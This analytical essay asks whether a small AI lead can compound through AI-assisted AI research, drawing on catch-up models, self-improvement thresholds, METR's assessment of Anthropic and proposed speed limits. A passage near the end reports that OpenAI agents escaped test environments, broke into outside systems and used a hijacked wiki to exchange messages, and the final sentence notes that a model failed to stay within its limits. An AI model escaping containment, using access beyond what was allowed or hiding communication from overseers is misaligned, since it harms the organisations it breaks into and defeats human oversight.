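lead in the field = *L* + *B* − *A*

Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival in AI models but takes 36 months to adopt a new model, while the rival takes 24. The rival will have the capability in the field six months earlier.

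Rich countries' armed forces can take years to adopt even a chatbot. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave its roughly 3 million staff access to Google's Gemini for unclassified work. Google had released the first Gemini models two years earlier, although parts of the American armed forces had tried other chatbots in the meantime. Trusting AI to choose targets is much harder than using it to find documents.

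The delay may be shorter once an army has built the connections and trained its people, because it can then replace the old model with a better one. When a new type of drone appears over Ukraine, the team behind the sound-detection network needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its AI, and then updates all the stations remotely. A country that already has such systems could benefit from a lead of a few months, if the new model runs on the country's existing computers.

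Some capabilities take almost no time to adopt. A model that can break into computer networks, as Claude Mythos Preview did in British tests, works through software alone, so an intelligence agency could use it within days. In the formula, *A* and *B* are then close to zero, and the whole lead in models carries over. Defenders can still take months to install updates. A six-month lead could therefore help a cyberattacker a great deal but do very little for an army waiting for a better drone.

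## AI research inside the laboratories: could a small secret lead grow?

AI research takes place on computers, so a developer can put a new model to work on it almost at once. The strongest argument for a lasting lead depends on this. Suppose a company finishes a model slightly better than anyone else's and keeps it to itself. Its researchers use the model to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, so they finish the next model sooner than their rivals finish theirs. They then use that model to build the one after it. Rivals can't distil the secret model because they can't query it, and they may not even know that it exists. To catch up, they have to learn the company's secrets from a spy or a former employee, or come up with the same ideas themselves.

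The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let a project take complete control of the world. In his analysis, whether a project gains such a lead depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If that takes days, a project a few months ahead will probably finish before the next one starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably go through the transition at the same time.

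In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a fictional American company keeps its best models for its own research. One model triples the speed at which the company's algorithms improve, and a later one raises it to about 50 times the normal speed. Chinese spies steal the first model, but China has fewer chips to run it on. China's best developer is only about two months behind when the later model arrives, but at its new speed the American company can make about eight years of ordinary progress in two months.

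### An illustrative model of catching up

The scenario is a story, and the following model is only an illustration with invented numbers, but it separates two things that secrecy could change. Let *L* be the leader's level and *F* the follower's, measured on a scale without an upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete. Each year they grow by

leader: *aL*

follower: *bF* + *d*(*L* − *F*)

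Here *a* and *b* are the rates at which the two improve through their own work. The catch-up term *d* covers everything the follower gets from the leader, including copied answers, published papers and new employees. The larger the gap, the more there is to copy. The follower's share of the leader's level, *F*/*L*, then settles at

*d* / (*d* + *a* − *b*)

Suppose both developers grew at a rate of 0.5 a year until AI assistants doubled the leader's rate to 1. With *d* = 1, the follower's share settles at 67%, which puts it about 5 months behind. If the leader hides its models and *d* falls to 0.25, the share settles at 33% and the follower is about 13 months behind.

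Neither lag grows further. The leader keeps its faster rate permanently, but as the gap widens, the follower has more to copy, until copying offsets the leader's faster rate. At steady rates, the lead grows indefinitely only if *d* is zero and nothing gets out.

If both developers improve equally fast on their own, so that *a* = *b*, the follower's share approaches 100% for any *d* above zero. Secrecy then only delays the follower's catching up. With *d* = 1, the remaining gap, as a share of the leader's level, halves every 8 months, and with *d* = 0.25, it halves every 33 months.

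Theft closes the gap in one step. In the case with *d* = 0.25, a follower that steals the leader's model and can run it immediately goes from 33% to 100%. If the leader's own rate is still twice the follower's, the leader regains half of its lost advantage in about 11 months.

### When growth itself accelerates

The balance between copying and research breaks down if progress keeps getting faster. Suppose the leader's level doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on. The follower goes through exactly the same levels six months later, and nothing spreads between them. (The leader's level in month *t* is 24/(24 − *t*), and the follower's is 24/(30 − *t*).)

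| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Leader's level as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 |

The lag is six months in every row, but the difference in level keeps growing. If the level doubled every year, a six-month lag would always put the leader at 1.4 times the follower's level.

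A moderate amount of leakage wouldn't prevent this. In the last row, the leader grows at a rate of 8 a year and the follower at 1.6. With these rates and *d* = 1, the earlier formula gives the follower a share of 14%, compared with 67% for the same leakage when progress was slower.

The formula reaches infinity in month 24, which no real process can do, so growth must slow at some point. The follower still reaches each level six months after the leader. To make the lead last, the leader would have to use those six months to stop the follower, which would turn a technical lead into what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

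### How strong the feedback is

Progress accelerates by itself only if each improvement speeds up the next one by enough. Nine economists, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how much is enough. They start from *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given capability. With the number of researchers and chips held constant, acceleration sustains itself if

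*p* + *qr* > 1

A 1% rise in efficiency directly changes the rate of new discoveries by *p* per cent. *p* is below 1 when good ideas become harder to find, as they have in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. The same rise in efficiency also increases the models' capability by *r* per cent, and each 1% increase in capability speeds up discoveries by *q* per cent.

If *p* is 0.6, *r* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, all invented values, the sum is 0.9. Efficiency then still improves, but at a falling rate unless the developer adds people or chips. If better models raise *q* to 1, the sum is 1.1 and progress speeds up even without more people or chips.

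In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the gain has been about 9% a point since coding agents appeared. The record on the index rose by about 16 points between March and November 2026, which would multiply research productivity by about four at 9% a point and by more than nine at 15%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

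Progress can still be fast below the threshold, because developers keep buying chips and hiring people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a "reproduction number" like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The effects of an improvement compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In the paper's simplest model, making researchers more productive speeds up progress without changing this number. A company can also cross the threshold before progress visibly accelerates, so even the leader might not notice at first.

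The loop could weaken in several ways. AI may help with only part of the job. Suppose two steps of training each take half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient. Total use falls from 100 units to 55, and further improvement in that step can't bring it below 50. Some techniques also have a ceiling. If software uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better software can at most double that share. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts". A company that had a spurt first would pull ahead, then stall at the limit while its rivals caught up.

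*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, expects this kind of friction everywhere. It argues that as a developer puts more agents and computing power on a problem, the agents duplicate more of one another's work, so in hindsight progress should look closer to a straight line than an exponential. Two of the economists are less sure. In a note published by METR (2026), they review possible bottlenecks in data, computing power and experiments, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

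Secrecy weakens one of the feedback loops, in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop already operates within single companies. A developer that hides its best model gives up the revenue from selling it. The developer can still use the model in its own research, but a rival that sells a slightly worse model can buy more chips, and training compute has so far been the main driver of progress at the frontier.

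### What the laboratories report

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The same month OpenAI claimed, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

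Both companies chose what to measure and measured it themselves. The share of work that a model leads is also a poor measure of speed. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and progress no faster if that quarter wasn't what was slowing it down. Anthropic reported in a September system card that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that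 AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

This is closer to the September system card than it looks. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, still less than double.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR warns that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

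Employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, where users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, but a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. If half of a research project's time goes to work that AI speeds up 12-fold and the other half to waiting for experiments to finish, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

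Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report, made to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

Part of the disagreement about whether AI is already improving itself comes from different uses of the term *recursive self-improvement*. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined it as an AI system designing its own successor with no human help, and said "We are not there yet". Three months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, but he meant AI's growing part in building the next generation, a much weaker condition.

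Whether Anthropic can keep a lead depends less on how fast it is moving than on whether its rivals are moving equally fast. If Amodei is right that the whole industry is speeding up, *a* and *b* rise together and secrecy only delays the followers. If one company were pulling away, the gaps in the public rankings should be widening. There is little sign of that so far, although the rankings leave out unreleased models.

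### Models that nobody outside can use

METR's assessment gives an unusual view of what a developer keeps to itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models, which METR knew as Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 2 had been finished for at least three months when METR published its report. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days later, and one of the three models may have become it.

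METR also found a model that Anthropic had left unreleased in 2022, but a private model was less useful then because it could do little research. A few months before the employees reported being 12 times as productive, they had claimed only about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

The frontier has recently advanced by about 2 points a month on the Epoch index, so a model three months ahead of anything rivals can use would be about 6 points better. As a rough estimate, if each point makes research 9% more productive, that lead would make research about 1.7 times as productive. The company's pace would increase by less, because more effort brings diminishing returns, and rivals may have private models too. If each point instead made research 15% more productive, as self-sustaining acceleration requires, the same lead would make research 2.3 times as productive.

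On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. The same model was also behind OpenAI's claim in September to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so outsiders can verify those proofs without trusting OpenAI. OpenAI warned that the other manuscripts could contain errors.

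The manuscripts are good evidence that OpenAI had a capability its customers couldn't buy. They don't show how far its model was ahead of other companies' private models, or whether it was equally good at AI research. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a program can check a proof in minutes, while testing a new training method may take weeks and thousands of chips. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this case, in which AI advances quickly on tasks that are easy to verify and much more slowly on others.

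A hidden model can also be hard for its owner to use. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in the summer, broke into Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to exchange messages and got into a non-public Medicare portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed at least one leading laboratory, OpenAI, by weeks to months, which is as long as a typical lead.

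### Spending a lead on safety

People who want to keep the American lead disagree about what it is for. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts". 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen the restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

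Amodei wants developers to take more time before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if they used it to make their models trustworthy. He proposes placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then setting common limits among democratic countries, then reaching an agreement that includes China. He doesn't want to halt training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also supports chip controls and stronger protection against theft and distillation, because he doesn't want China to overtake the United States.

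The current lead alone is too short to give American developers an extra year or two for safety work. If China is six and a half months behind and keeps its pace while American developers work at half speed, it will catch up after 13 months, and they will have gained six and a half extra months. If keeping rivals from distilling American models doubled the lead, as the Institute for Progress's estimate implies, American developers could work at half speed for 26 months and gain 13 extra months.

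The calculation treats China's pace as fixed, but in the catch-up model part of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, so when the leader slows down, the follower does too. The follower overtakes only if the leader's rate *a* falls below *b*, the rate the follower can manage alone. How much American developers can safely slow down therefore depends on how fast Chinese developers could progress without American models, which the two sides of the distillation dispute disagree about.

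In November, Amodei also called for legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic will start by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, and the wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A two-week wait slows research little at present, because researchers can keep using the previous model. It would start to matter if AI took over the whole process of building models. A system that could build its successor in one day could produce 365 generations a year, but only 24 with a 14-day wait after each one. The rule therefore limits the compounding that a secret lead would need to grow. But it applies only to Anthropic, so a rival that doesn't wait gets up to 14 days' more use out of each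 model.

Amodei also argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, because they compete with it for employees and customers. He admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company that is behind can still use this method, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (thezvi) responds to that admission in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic's racing makes others race too, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low to justify it.

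Parrack thinks that the United States has room to slow down, because its real advantage is in chips. He puts that advantage at nine to one (80,000 Hours puts it at 16 to one) and calls the lead in research "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal or distil it. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor, which he estimates makes its research 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The American company could therefore use 57% of its chips for research, still do research 1.4 times as fast as its competitor, and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

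He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies can't. Four Chinese companies of equal size would together have more computing power than the leading American one, so a national project could erase the advantage his plan depends on.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments give up safety rules in return for an advantage that disappears within months. He cites the gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures are Stanford HAI's flawed Arena percentages, and even by that measure the gap had stopped shrinking by March 2026.

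Abiri's argument doesn't depend on the gap vanishing, however. A six-month lead wouldn't justify abolishing rules permanently unless it proved decisive. The most plausible way it could is through AI speeding up AI research, so that gains compound, and Abiri's evidence comes from a time when AI did little research. If this feedback passes the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, past rates of catching up will be a poor guide to how quickly rivals can close the gap.

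Even then, a lead in models does not by itself give the leader power over others. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in a frontier model would turn into military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. He also asks why anyone assumes that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant. In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits during internal tests.
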